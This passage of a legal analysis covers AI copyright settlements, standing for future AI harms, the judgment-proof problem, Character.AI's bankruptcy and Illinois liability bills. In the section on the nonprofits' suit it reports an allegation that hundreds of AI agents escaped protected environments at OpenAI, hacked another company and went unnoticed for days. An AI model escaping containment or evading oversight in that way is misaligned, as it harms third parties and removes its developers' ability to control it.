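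A second class action, for unregistered books, looks impractical, even though two million lost sales at $15 would come to $30 million, enough to interest a law firm. The US works would have to be registered first, and the fee for each one is more than the $15 lost sale. The lawyers would also have to establish who owned two million copyrights without the presumption of ownership that made the first class manageable.

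Authors with small claims have a cheaper alternative to federal court in the Copyright Claims Board, a tribunal inside the Copyright Office. Since 2022 it has been able to award up to $7,500 in statutory damages for a work registered late, with a limit of $15,000 per case. Authors can use it without a lawyer. But the defendant has 60 days to opt out, and if it does, the author has to go to federal court or give up. A company that had copied millions of books would have a strong reason to opt out of every case.

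Authors are also running out of time to sue. Copyright owners have three years, and Anthropic made its downloads in 2021 and 2022. Most courts count from when the owner discovered the infringement or should have, so an author who first learned of it in 2025 may have until 2028. Anthropic is already using the time limit against authors who left the class, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat*.

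The suits filed since the settlement seem to fit this arithmetic. Owners of 1,802 works on the list opted out, and some then sued for more than the settlement offered. *An author who opted out of the Bartz settlement sues Anthropic* (PayAuthors, 2026) reports that Daniel Gilbert, who co-wrote a 2007 book on the game *World of Warcraft*, is representing himself in Massachusetts and seeking statutory damages. *After Opting Out Of Bartz, Authors File New Suit Against Anthropic* (Mealey's, 2026) describes a California case.

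Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* notes that people whom the settlement does not cover can still sue, and that some already are. But its two examples, the publisher of *Chicken Soup for the Soul* and the journalist John Carreyrou, both appear to be owners who opted out. They could have taken $3,000 but chose to try for up to $150,000, and neither option was open to authors who missed the registration deadline.

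### When the publisher failed to register

Often it was the publisher who missed the deadline. Publishing contracts commonly make registration the publisher's job, and many authors learned that it had not been done only when they looked for their books on the Works List. In 2026 the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, surveyed its members and others, and more than 500 authors replied. *Survey Results Detail Publishers' Failure to Register Authors' Copyrights* reports that authors said whether the publisher had kept its promise to register for 864 books, and that for 804 of them (93%) it had not. The Guild warns that authors with a grievance were more likely to respond, so the real failure rate is surely far lower. Still, 321 of the 804 books came out between 2019 and 2025, which suggests that the problem is not limited to older books.

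These authors may have a contract claim against the publisher, depending on the contract's wording. *Authors Guild Calls For Info on Books Without Copyright Registration* (Hershberger, 2026) reports that some contracts provide that the publisher "shall" register the work and others only that it "may". An author would also have to show that Anthropic had downloaded her book before the relevant date, and finding it in LibGen today does not prove that. Her share of the lost payment would usually be about $1,600, again too little to pay for a lawsuit.

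Macmillan told authors and agents that the missing registrations were "largely our mistake" and promised to pay affected authors what they would have received from the settlement. As of spring 2026, Writer Beware knew of no other publisher that had done the same. In September the Authors Guild (2026) publicly asked publishers to pay for the works they had failed to register.

Macmillan has promised to compensate authors whose books it forgot to register, but Anthropic, which copied those books, still pays nothing for them.

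The court could relax its own deadlines, and it accepted a late opt-out from an author in Mexico who spoke Spanish, had not understood the notice and had suffered a stroke. Section 412 has no such exception, even for an author whose publisher had promised to register her book and told her nothing.

### Whether payment should depend on registration

Registration is useful in a case of this size. It gave the administrator names and addresses, and notices reached potential owners of 99.5% of the listed works. It also let Anthropic know exactly which claims it was settling. Without registration certificates, the court might have faced ownership disputes over millions of books, and the registered authors might have waited years longer for their money.

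Section 412 also limits liability in cases where the copying was less blatant. Almost everything people write or photograph is automatically copyrighted. If statutory damages were available for all of it, a developer that lost a suit over a billion web pages would owe at least $200 billion, even if every infringement was innocent. Some limit is necessary, and registration at least gives authors a way to protect themselves in advance.

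The justification is weaker for pirated books. A public register can warn a careful user that a work has an owner, but Anthropic knew it was downloading from pirate libraries. It also had catalogues listing the titles, authors and publishers of many of the books. Registration may be a good reason to trust an author's proof of ownership, but an unregistered author has lost as much from the copying as a registered one.

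The settlement probably still deters piracy despite the exclusion. Its $1.5 billion comes to about $214 for each of the seven million files, much more than most of the books would have cost to buy. But the exclusion weakens the deterrent for developers that copy mainly unregistered or foreign books, because they could expect to pay far less.

A settlement can include unregistered works if both sides agree. In *Reed Elsevier v. Muchnick* (2010), a case about freelance articles that publishers had put into electronic databases, the Supreme Court held that section 411(a) did not deprive a court of the power to approve such a settlement. An appeals court rejected the settlement in that case the following year because it gave less money to the writers with the weakest claims, who had no separate lawyers to bargain for them. A revised version still covered unregistered articles. Alsup cited the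 appeals court's decision in explaining why a class with uniform rights would avoid such conflicts. The alternative would have been a second group with its own lawyers and a lower payment per book.

Congress could also separate proof of ownership from the size of the award. It already allows the Copyright Claims Board to award a smaller fixed sum to an owner who registers late, without requiring her to prove her loss. If federal courts could award the same sum, a defendant could no longer avoid it by opting out of the Board's process. Congress would have to cap the total for mass copying, because the combined awards for a billion web pages would otherwise be impossible to pay.

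## Harms that have not happened yet

People who fear a catastrophe from AI have a more basic problem than the unregistered authors did. Nobody disputed that Anthropic had copied those authors' books, but the catastrophe hasn't happened. If people sue for money, a court will usually tell them to wait until they are harmed. They may have a better chance if they ask a court to prevent the harm, but only if it is likely enough and would happen soon enough.

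### Why courts rarely pay for risk

Suppose a company releases a product that gives each of a million people a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 million injury. Each person's expected loss is $100. A court could make the company pay everyone $100 now, or wait and make it pay the people who get hurt.

| | Pay everyone for the risk now | Wait and pay the injured |
|---|---|---|
| People who receive money | 1 million | About 100 |
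| Payment to each | $100 | $1 million |
| Company's expected bill | $100 million | $100 million |
| If the company is bankrupt when the injuries appear | It has already paid | The injured get nothing |

A court could make a company pay $100 to everyone it exposes to a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 million injury, instead of $1 million to each person who is injured. The expected bill is the same, so in theory both methods give the company the same reason to be careful. The law professor Glen Robinson argued in 1985 for paying people for risk itself after toxic exposures, where an illness can take decades to appear. But paying for risk compensates people badly. Someone who suffers the $1 million injury gets $100, and nearly everybody else gets $100 for an injury that never comes. The court also has to know the odds of injury. Decades of health records might supply them for a chemical, but a new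 AI model has no such history.

In *TransUnion*, the case about false terrorist alerts, the Supreme Court ruled out damages in federal court for risk alone. Some plaintiffs' alerts had never left the company's files, but they argued that the company might have sent them out at any time. The majority answered that it hadn't, and compared these plaintiffs to a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and has no claim for damages because she arrives safely. A person at risk may still seek an injunction, the majority said, which is a court order to do or stop doing something, if the harm is sufficiently imminent and substantial.

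### Exposure without illness

Michael Buckley, a pipefitter, worked in asbestos dust beneath New York's Grand Central Terminal for about an hour a day over three years. His experts put his added risk of dying from an asbestos-related disease at 1% to 5%, but he had no symptoms. He sued the railway that employed him for his fear of cancer and for the cost of extra medical check-ups, $950 a year for 36 years. The railway admitted negligence.

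In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected both claims under the federal law that covers injured railway workers. Tens of millions of Americans may have had some contact with dangerous substances, and the majority worried that paying healthy people would leave less money for sick ones. The Court refused a lump sum for check-ups but left open a narrower arrangement, such as a fund that pays for each check-up as it happens.

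Some states, including Pennsylvania, West Virginia and Massachusetts, allow claims for medical monitoring. The plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant wrongfully exposed her to something hazardous, that this significantly raised her risk of a serious disease, and that a test she would not otherwise need could catch the disease early. She recovers the cost of the test but nothing for the increased risk. Michigan, New York and New Hampshire have refused such claims from people with no present injury.

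An AI incident could produce a similar cost. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital may have to search for hidden back doors long afterwards, although it would also have an ordinary claim for the break-in. An individual has no check-up to take for a catastrophe that could start anywhere. The nearest equivalent might be a fund for independent testing of the model, but that would examine the defendant's product instead of the plaintiff, which is very different from the medical cases.

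### How likely the harm must be

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the US government intercept foreigners' communications abroad. They regularly spoke to people the government might target, and some had begun flying overseas to talk in person. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that they lacked standing, because a threatened injury must be "certainly impending".

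The law would have hurt the plaintiffs only if the government targeted their contacts, used this power instead of another one, got a special court's approval, succeeded in intercepting something, and picked up the plaintiffs' conversations. If each step were independent and had a 70% chance, all five would happen about 17% of the time. Paying for flights didn't give the plaintiffs standing, because the majority would not let people create it by spending money to avoid a harm they feared.

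Taken literally, this test would shut out almost everyone until the harm arrived. But a footnote in *Clapper* acknowledged that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, and in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014) the justices treated the two tests as alternatives. They have never said what percentage counts as substantial. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), conventional alfalfa growers had standing to challenge the government's decision to deregulate a genetically modified variety. Bees could carry its pollen into their fields, so they already had to pay for testing. (The Court overturned a nationwide ban on planting the crop anyway.)

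Plaintiffs suing AI companies have struggled even with the looser test. JURIST's *US judge dismisses media outlets' copyright suit against OpenAI* (2024) reports that Judge McMahon refused Raw Story an injunction because she thought ChatGPT was unlikely to reproduce one of the publishers' articles. In a privacy suit over Google's Gemini, according to Inside Class Actions, the court saw no "real or immediate threat" because the plaintiffs could switch off the feature that worried them. The Gemini court's reasoning would not apply to a bystander, who cannot switch off somebody else's model.

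Even the federal government has lost a case because the harm it claimed had not happened yet. It went to court to stop Hawaii from suing fossil fuel companies. The summary in ELR's *United States v. Hawaii* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a judge held that the government lacked standing, because its injury depended on the outcome of a lawsuit that nobody had yet filed.

All these tests are mainly about probability, but expected harm also depends on the event's severity. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of 80 million deaths, yet few people would call a 1% chance "certainly impending". Some judges adjust for severity. In *Mountain States Legal Foundation v. Glickman*, a 1996 case about forest fires, a federal appeals court said that the more drastic the injury, the smaller the increase in its probability needed for standing.

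### A resident who tried to stop a model

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii who campaigns for AI safety, sued OpenAI in May 2025. Representing himself, he asked the US District Court for the District of Hawaii to keep the company's products out of the state until it showed that it had comprehensive safety measures. Judge Jill Otake dismissed the case, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025), that September, finding that Hunt lacked standing.

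Otake first found that Hunt had not shown an injury. She quoted eight of his allegations, all about what AI could or might do, such as disrupting professional jobs or misrepresenting Hawaiian culture, and found them too speculative and too general. Hunt also had not shown that these harms would affect him differently from other residents, and his expertise in AI safety did not give him a personal stake.

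The objection that everyone in Hawaii shares the risk makes sense for damage to the state's culture or economy. It would be weaker against a claim that a model might kill the plaintiff, because death is a personal injury however many other people die. A plaintiff who made that claim would mainly have to show that the risk was substantial.

Otake said little about cause, but cause would be hard to prove in most cases of this kind. Before a disaster, nobody knows whose model will be involved. A developer can also argue that the harm would depend on a criminal's decision to misuse the model, or on a rival's carelessness.

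OpenAI pointed out that, even under the order Hunt proposed, other companies could go on offering similar systems in Hawaii. Hunt relied on *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state challenge the federal government's failure to regulate greenhouse gases, even though regulation might reduce global warming only slightly. Otake distinguished that case because Congress had authorised the challenge, and no statute gave Hunt a similar right. Hunt's order would also have left OpenAI free to release a dangerous model in California, and that model could do damage in Hawaii without being on sale there.

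So the case failed on injury and remedy before anyone examined the evidence about AI. It was a weak test, since Hunt had no outside lawyer and mostly pleaded economic and cultural disruption. But an earlier federal suit about AI's risks to humanity, *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), in which the judge reminded the plaintiffs that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting", also failed.

Otake allowed Hunt to try again. In October 2025, Hunt amended his complaint and asked for another order against OpenAI, and Otake told the company to respond, according to Law360's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). OpenAI answered that possible future harms were not an injury and that barring it from Hawaii would not prevent them, according to *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (Mealey's, 2025).

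### The same fear in a state court

Hunt argued that Hawaii's courts give standing to people with expertise and long involvement in a public issue. Otake replied that a plaintiff in federal court must meet the stricter federal test. If Hunt had sued in state court, OpenAI could probably have moved the case to federal court, but a federal judge who found no standing would normally have had to send it back.

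On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in state court in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful, including letting AI systems improve themselves, developing superintelligence, and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

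The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff sue only if it has lost money or property. They claim they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The California Supreme Court accepted a loss like this in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' organisation had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from the medical associations in the abortion-drug case. The nonprofits may therefore be able to show a present injury in California even though the catastrophe is in the future. Suing five companies together also weakens the objection that stopping one would achieve nothing, though developers elsewhere could continue.

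They still have to persuade a judge that the companies are breaking the law. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups begin with past incidents, alleging that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped from protected environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI didn't discover this for days. These incidents are better evidence than a forecast, but the victims were other organisations. Even a victim might not get an injunction in federal court. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop could seek damages, but he had no standing to seek an order against chokeholds because he couldn't show that the police were likely to choke him again.

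The forecasts are less useful than they look. The groups cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at roughly 25%. That estimate covers the future of AI as a whole, so it does not show how much danger the next model adds or how much an injunction would remove. The groups also quote a 2015 remark by Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. Hunt used the same remark in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, but admitted that Altman was "probably joking".

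As of November 13, no defendant had responded to the nonprofits and no judge had ruled. Florida's attorney general was also waiting for a decision on a September request for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

### People not yet born

A catastrophe could also harm people who do not exist yet. In some property disputes, courts can appoint a guardian for the future beneficiaries of a family trust, but the trust already gives those people a share. Most American states let a child sue over an injury she suffered in the womb, but usually only if she is born alive, so she has no claim if a disaster prevents her birth.

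Lawyers have tested the rights of future generations mainly in environmental cases.

| Case | What the plaintiffs challenged | Main legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Juliana v. United States* (filed 2015) | Federal support for fossil fuels as a whole | Due process under the US Constitution | Courts dismissed it, and it ended in 2025 |
| *Held v. Montana* (2024) | A state law that barred agencies from considering greenhouse gases in environmental reviews | A right to a clean and healthful environment in the state constitution | Montana's Supreme Court held the law unconstitutional |
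| *Oposa v. Factoran* (Philippines, 1993) | Licences to cut timber | A constitutional right to a balanced and healthful ecology | The Supreme Court let the case go ahead |
| *Neubauer v. Germany* (2021) | A climate law with too little detail about emissions after 2030 | Constitutional protection of freedom, and a duty towards future generations | Parliament had to revise the law |

The *Juliana* plaintiffs were 21 young people, an environmental group and the climate scientist James Hansen, who acted as guardian for future generations. In 2020 a federal appeals court accepted that some of the young people had already suffered concrete injuries (one had left her home because of water shortages) and had adequately linked them to federal policy. The plaintiffs lost 2–1 because the majority thought no court could order and supervise a national plan to phase out fossil fuels.

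The 16 young people in *Held* asked for much less, since the judges only had to strike down a statute. They had also proved their own injuries at trial, and their constitution protected the environment "for present and future generations".

*Oposa* is the only one of these cases in which the court expressly let living children sue on behalf of unborn generations. It had little direct effect, because the Supreme Court sent the case back for trial and the plaintiffs did not pursue it. The legal scholar Dante Gatmaytan pointed this out and called the case a Pyrrhic victory.

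The German judges held that people not yet born have no individual rights that anyone can enforce today. They relied instead on the freedom of young people already alive. A statute already in force let Germany use up most of its remaining carbon budget by 2030, so the cuts needed afterwards could severely restrict almost everything these people did. Parliament responded by raising the 2030 target from a 55% cut in emissions to 65%.

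Someone suing over AI would find these victories hard to copy because the defendants were all governments. Hunt tried, citing Hawaii's public trust law and a 2024 settlement called Nāwahine, according to MLex's *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* (2025). In that settlement, Hawaii promised a group of young people that it would decarbonise its transport system. Otake held that the public trust doctrine imposes duties on the state, not private companies, and she did not let him amend that claim. A closer parallel to *Held* would be a challenge to a state law that stopped agencies from considering the dangers of AI. The German argument would be harder to adapt because nobody can measure AI risk against a fixed budget, as scientists can with carbon.

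### Whether courts should wait

Judges are poor forecasters, which is one reason to wait until harm occurs. After an accident, they can find out what failed and whether a reasonable company would have prevented it, but beforehand they may have only competing predictions. In 2008 two men asked the federal court in Hawaii to help stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. An appeals court held in 2010 that a speculative fear was not an injury, and the collider has operated for years without the disaster they feared.

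An order to stop developing AI would also affect people who aren't in court, such as patients who might benefit from a better model. OpenAI argued in Hunt's case that the subject was a political question, but Otake did not decide whether it was. Hunt complained that Congress had not passed meaningful safety legislation and that his own efforts to get a bill through in Hawaii had failed. Judges could reasonably see a failed bill as the legislature's decision, even if the decision was a bad one.

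Waiting for a harm to happen before hearing a case makes sense only if someone can still bring the case afterwards. After an irreversible catastrophe, there might be no surviving plaintiff, no company able to pay and no court. Judge Josephine Staton, dissenting in *Juliana*, compared the government's conduct to shutting down its only defences while an asteroid approaches. Damages awarded after smaller accidents might still make companies careful, but Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that this fails for disasters that are unlikely to come with a warning.

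Courts sometimes act before harm occurs. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a hazardous waste landfill above an abandoned coal mine in Wilsonville and dig up the waste. The villagers had expert evidence that the ground could sink and that particular chemicals could leak or explode. One judge wrote separately that a court should act on a lower probability if the possible harm is severe enough. The landfill had state permits, so the case poses a problem for OpenAI's argument, in MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025), that public nuisance does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, though the danger at Wilsonville was concrete.

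The argument from irreversibility is a good reason not to demand near certainty. But a plaintiff could make the same argument against every new model, and it gives a judge no way to tell dangerous models from safe ones. A suit would be stronger with evidence about a particular model, such as a failed safety test that its developer ignored.

A legislature could require specific tests before release and allow suits against developers that skip them. The judge would then decide whether the company had run the tests, which is much easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe. In federal court, the plaintiff would still need a concrete interest of her own. When Congress has given her a procedural right to protect that interest, the Supreme Court relaxes the requirements that the harm be imminent and that a ruling be likely to remedy it, but it has mostly done so in suits against the government.

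## Harms larger than the defendant can pay

If a court orders an AI developer to pay for a disaster and the damages exceed everything the company owns, the victims bear the rest. The company also has too little reason to prevent the disaster in the first place, because it can never lose more than it owns. Steven Shavell analysed this problem in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. It affects small companies after ordinary accidents, and it would affect even the richest AI developer after a catastrophe.

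### A precaution the company won't buy

Suppose a firm has $10 billion in assets, and its product has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm. A precaution costing $300 million a year would halve that chance. The firm is strictly liable, and every victim sues.

| | Without the precaution | With it | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to society | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
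| Damages the firm can expect to pay | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |

Society would gain $500 million from a $300 million precaution. The firm would be spending $300 million to save $50 million, so it declines.

When a harm is larger than the defendant can pay, a court can't fix the problem by awarding more. A firm with $10 billion in assets would lose the same $10 billion whether the court ordered it to pay $100 billion or $1 trillion.

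Under strict liability, the firm would need $60 billion in assets for the precaution to be worth its cost. Under negligence, it would need only $30 billion if courts treated the precaution as due care, because a firm that took it would then owe nothing after an accident. With $10 billion, the firm would not take the precaution under either rule. Shavell's article concludes more generally that negligence remains effective for somewhat poorer defendants than strict liability does.

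Firms have even less incentive to take precautions that limit the size of a disaster. A containment system that left the 1% annual chance of disaster unchanged but cut the harm from $100 billion to $10 billion would reduce society's expected losses by $900 million a year. It would save the firm nothing, because either disaster would bankrupt it.

The firm may also be running a business that it ought to close. If the product earns $400 million a year and benefits nobody else, it does more harm than good, because the expected harm is $1 billion. But the firm expects to pay only $100 million of that, so it keeps selling. Nor will it volunteer to insure itself fully. Even with no mark-up, $100 billion of cover would cost $1 billion a year, ten times what the firm expects to lose without it. (This is one argument for making such cover compulsory.)

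The argument so far assumes that the firm's owners care only about legal liability. Most companies also worry about their reputation, and managers may fear losing their careers or going to prison. These pressures matter, but they don't grow in proportion to the harm either, because a firm can't lose more than all of its customers.

### When there is nobody left to pay

The largest AI companies are worth far more than $10 billion. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that Anthropic raised money in 2026 at a valuation of $900 billion. Its owners would hate to lose that value, so the whole amount counts towards deterrence. Victims could collect much less, because the valuation depends on future profits, and few investors would still expect profits from a company that had just caused a catastrophe.

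American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that rate, even $900 billion would cover only about 70,000 deaths. Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans, so an equally deadly engineered pandemic would do more than $13 trillion of harm in the United States alone.

Insurance would not fill the gap. The American property and casualty insurance industry has roughly $1 trillion in capital to absorb unexpected losses, and it needs that money for hurricanes and car crashes too. The government could borrow more than any insurer, but taxpayers would have to repay the debt, and many of them would be victims or their relatives. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this gap an "extreme judgment-proof problem" and points out that in an existential disaster the government could not pay either.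 Weil calls a risk "uninsurable" when the harm would be so large that no court could enforce a compensatory damages award.

In the worst cases, no plaintiff or court would survive, so the company would not lose even its assets to a lawsuit. If the firm in the example also had a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing human extinction, that risk would add nothing to the damages it could expect to pay. The same would be true of a developer with $10 trillion, because nobody would be left to claim the money.

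An executive has some reason to be careful even without the threat of a lawsuit, because he would die too. But he is risking his life for a chance at enormous wealth or influence, while the other eight billion people bear the same risk for a much smaller reward, or none. He may also believe that a rival would build the same system anyway, so that by holding back he would give up the reward without being any safer.

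When a disaster would cause more harm than a developer could pay for, the developer has to face financial pressure beforehand. Trout proposes that the government charge developers a fee for each training run based on its estimated risk, and Weil proposes higher damages for smaller accidents that serve as a warning.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A company can run out of money without causing a catastrophe. Investors valued Character.AI, the chatbot company that Megan Garcia sued, at $1 billion in 2023. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reports that Google rehired Character.AI's two founders in August 2024 and licensed some of its technology, in a deal worth $2.7 billion. Garcia sued two months later. In January 2026, she and other families agreed in principle to settle, with no disclosed terms and no admission of liability in the court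 filings.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. It blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The costs were probably the larger problem. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it called an improvement.

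In December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for Character.ai's app, brand and AI models. Its bid was worth just over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. Both sales still need the judge's approval, and the hearing is on December 7 and 8.

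It is unclear what the families will receive. The settlement terms are secret, and the early bankruptcy filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not address how the court would treat the lawsuits. But the published figures suggest there may be little to share.

- The two sales would bring in about $45 million in cash, if Disney pays its whole price that way.
- The company expects to complete them around December 31. If it went on losing money at the August rate, it would lose another $21 million to $24 million between filing for bankruptcy and then.
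- It owes more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Bankruptcy petitions usually give debts in broad bands, and one band runs from $50 million to $100 million, so the true figure could be much higher.

On these numbers, creditors as a group might recover less than half of what they are owed. Any cash the company already had would raise that share, and lawyers' fees would lower it. The families might recover a smaller share than the average creditor, because lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy are generally paid first. For example, if $15 million were left for $75 million of ordinary claims, a family owed $5 million would get $1 million.

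If Character.AI went bankrupt, the families who settled might be better off because they also sued Google, arguing that Character.AI's founders had developed the underlying technology while working at Google. If Google has agreed to pay some or all of the settlement, those families may lose little. A family with a new claim would have to persuade a court that Google was responsible, or else seek payment alongside Character.AI's other creditors. The buyer of a bankrupt company's assets usually takes them free of old claims, so the app could continue under a new owner while earlier victims shared the sale price.

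Forty-two attorneys general objected on November 23 to the planned sale of the Character.AI app, which included the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them belonging to people registered as minors. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), users had discussed suicidal thoughts and eating disorders with characters posing as therapists. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or delete data when users asked, and could resell the data. The company had told users in that policy that it did not sell personal information for money.

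The states also complained that nobody knew who was behind Smirks and Pangs, which had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that the judge accepted it in that role after it named its backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors. At the states' urging, the court had also ordered that a privacy ombudsman be appointed to review the sale.

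Character.AI has since met one of the states' demands. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it promised that no under-18 accounts or associated data would go to the buyer. It denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer, and said the data was moving with the platform so that users could keep their characters and chats. The buyer would still get adults' chats, and presumably those of children who had lied about their age.

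Every restriction on the data protects the people who confided in the chatbots, but may also lower the sale price and leave less money for bereaved families. A solvent company could have paid the families without selling anyone's conversations.

### Paying victims in shares

Clearview AI also lacked the money to pay its victims, who accepted part of the company instead. Clearview sells facial recognition to police forces, and it built its database by copying billions of photographs from the internet. People in the photographs sued, many of them under an Illinois privacy law that allows damages of $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. If a million Illinois residents had each had one $1,000 claim, Clearview would have owed them $1 billion. According to the settlement documents, the company was worth about $225 million.

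The settlement gave the class a 23% stake, worth about $52 million on that estimate. A federal judge in Chicago approved it in March 2025. The class would get its money if Clearview went public or somebody bought it. A court-appointed representative could also sell the stake, or ask for 17% of Clearview's revenue over a set period instead. More than twenty attorneys general objected, partly because Clearview could continue the business the victims had sued over.

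Payment in shares works best for a company that is valuable but short of cash. It avoids a forced sale, lets the victims benefit if the company grows, and takes a significant part of the existing owners' stake. It also gives people who object to facial recognition a financial interest in its success.

Shares compensate victims much less reliably when the company may fail. If Character.AI's victims had received 23% of the company in 2023, when investors valued it at $1 billion, their stake would have been worth $230 million on paper. Shareholders are paid after every creditor in a bankruptcy, so by December 2026 the stake would probably have been worth nothing. Shares also can't do much about a harm larger than the value of the whole company. In the $100 billion disaster example, victims who took over the entire firm would still be $90 billion short.

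### A bill to remove the plaintiff

A bill in Illinois would have freed developers from liability for some of the largest disasters, even if they could pay. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill, Senate Bill 3444, in February 2026. Its text, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), defines a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model causes or materially enables. The harm must also result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model itself doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

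A developer would not be liable for a critical harm if it met three conditions:

1. It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
2. It published a safety protocol on its website, and followed it before releasing the model.
3. It published a transparency report when it released the model, summarising its safety tests and what it had done about the risks.

The developer could redact both documents to protect trade secrets or security. It could skip them if it did not reasonably foresee that the new model would differ materially in capabilities or risk from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements or giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

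The first condition matters most to victims, because it would protect a developer that was merely careless. If a company's protocol left out a test that any reasonable developer would have run, and the model then helped somebody make a nerve agent, the victims could lose even if they proved negligence. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the defendant's state of mind.

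The bill would also have created a strange threshold. Suppose a careless developer's model seriously injured 99 people, each with $5 million in losses, and did little property damage. The developer would owe $495 million, but might owe nothing if the model injured one more person.

OpenAI supported the bill. PPC Land (2026) reports that Caitlin Niedermeyer, of OpenAI's Global Affairs team, testified against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and said that state laws could work if they led towards a common federal system. The company said this approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while getting the technology to people and businesses.

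A better argument for the bill than the one about patchworks is that if victims of a huge disaster could never collect most of their damages, they would give up little by losing the right to sue. In return, the public would get safety protocols and test results. This trade would be reasonable if immunity began where the developer's money ran out, but it began at $1 billion. A company worth $900 billion could pay for a disaster of that size many times over, so the bill would have removed liability in cases where victims could still collect.

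Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". It supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Weil, who has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, called SB 3444's approach "pretty indefensible". The policy director of Secure AI, an advocacy group, cited a poll in which 90% of Illinois respondents opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll question did not mention the safety plans that developers would have to publish in return for the exemption.

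Congress has protected industries from lawsuits before, but it has not always provided another way to compensate the injured. In 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the vaccine business, it sharply limited suits over childhood vaccines but created a fund for injured people, financed by a small tax on each dose. In 2005 it barred most suits against gun makers over crimes committed with their products, and created no fund. SB 3444 resembled the gun law because it offered the victims of an AI disaster no other source of money.

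Even the bill's sponsor, Cunningham, wrote in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee, where it had started, on May 22, and it had still not left committee by mid-July.

Illinois instead passed a different AI safety law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, only the state attorney general can enforce it, so private citizens can't sue under it. That restriction is much smaller than SB 3444's, because declining to create a new right to sue does not cancel the rights victims already have under tort law.

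SB 315 takes effect on January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). The attorney general can seek them without waiting for a disaster, and any frontier developer could afford them. But the firm in Shavell's problem would not spend $300 million on a precaution to avoid a $3 million penalty.

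## Suits by state attorneys general against AI companies

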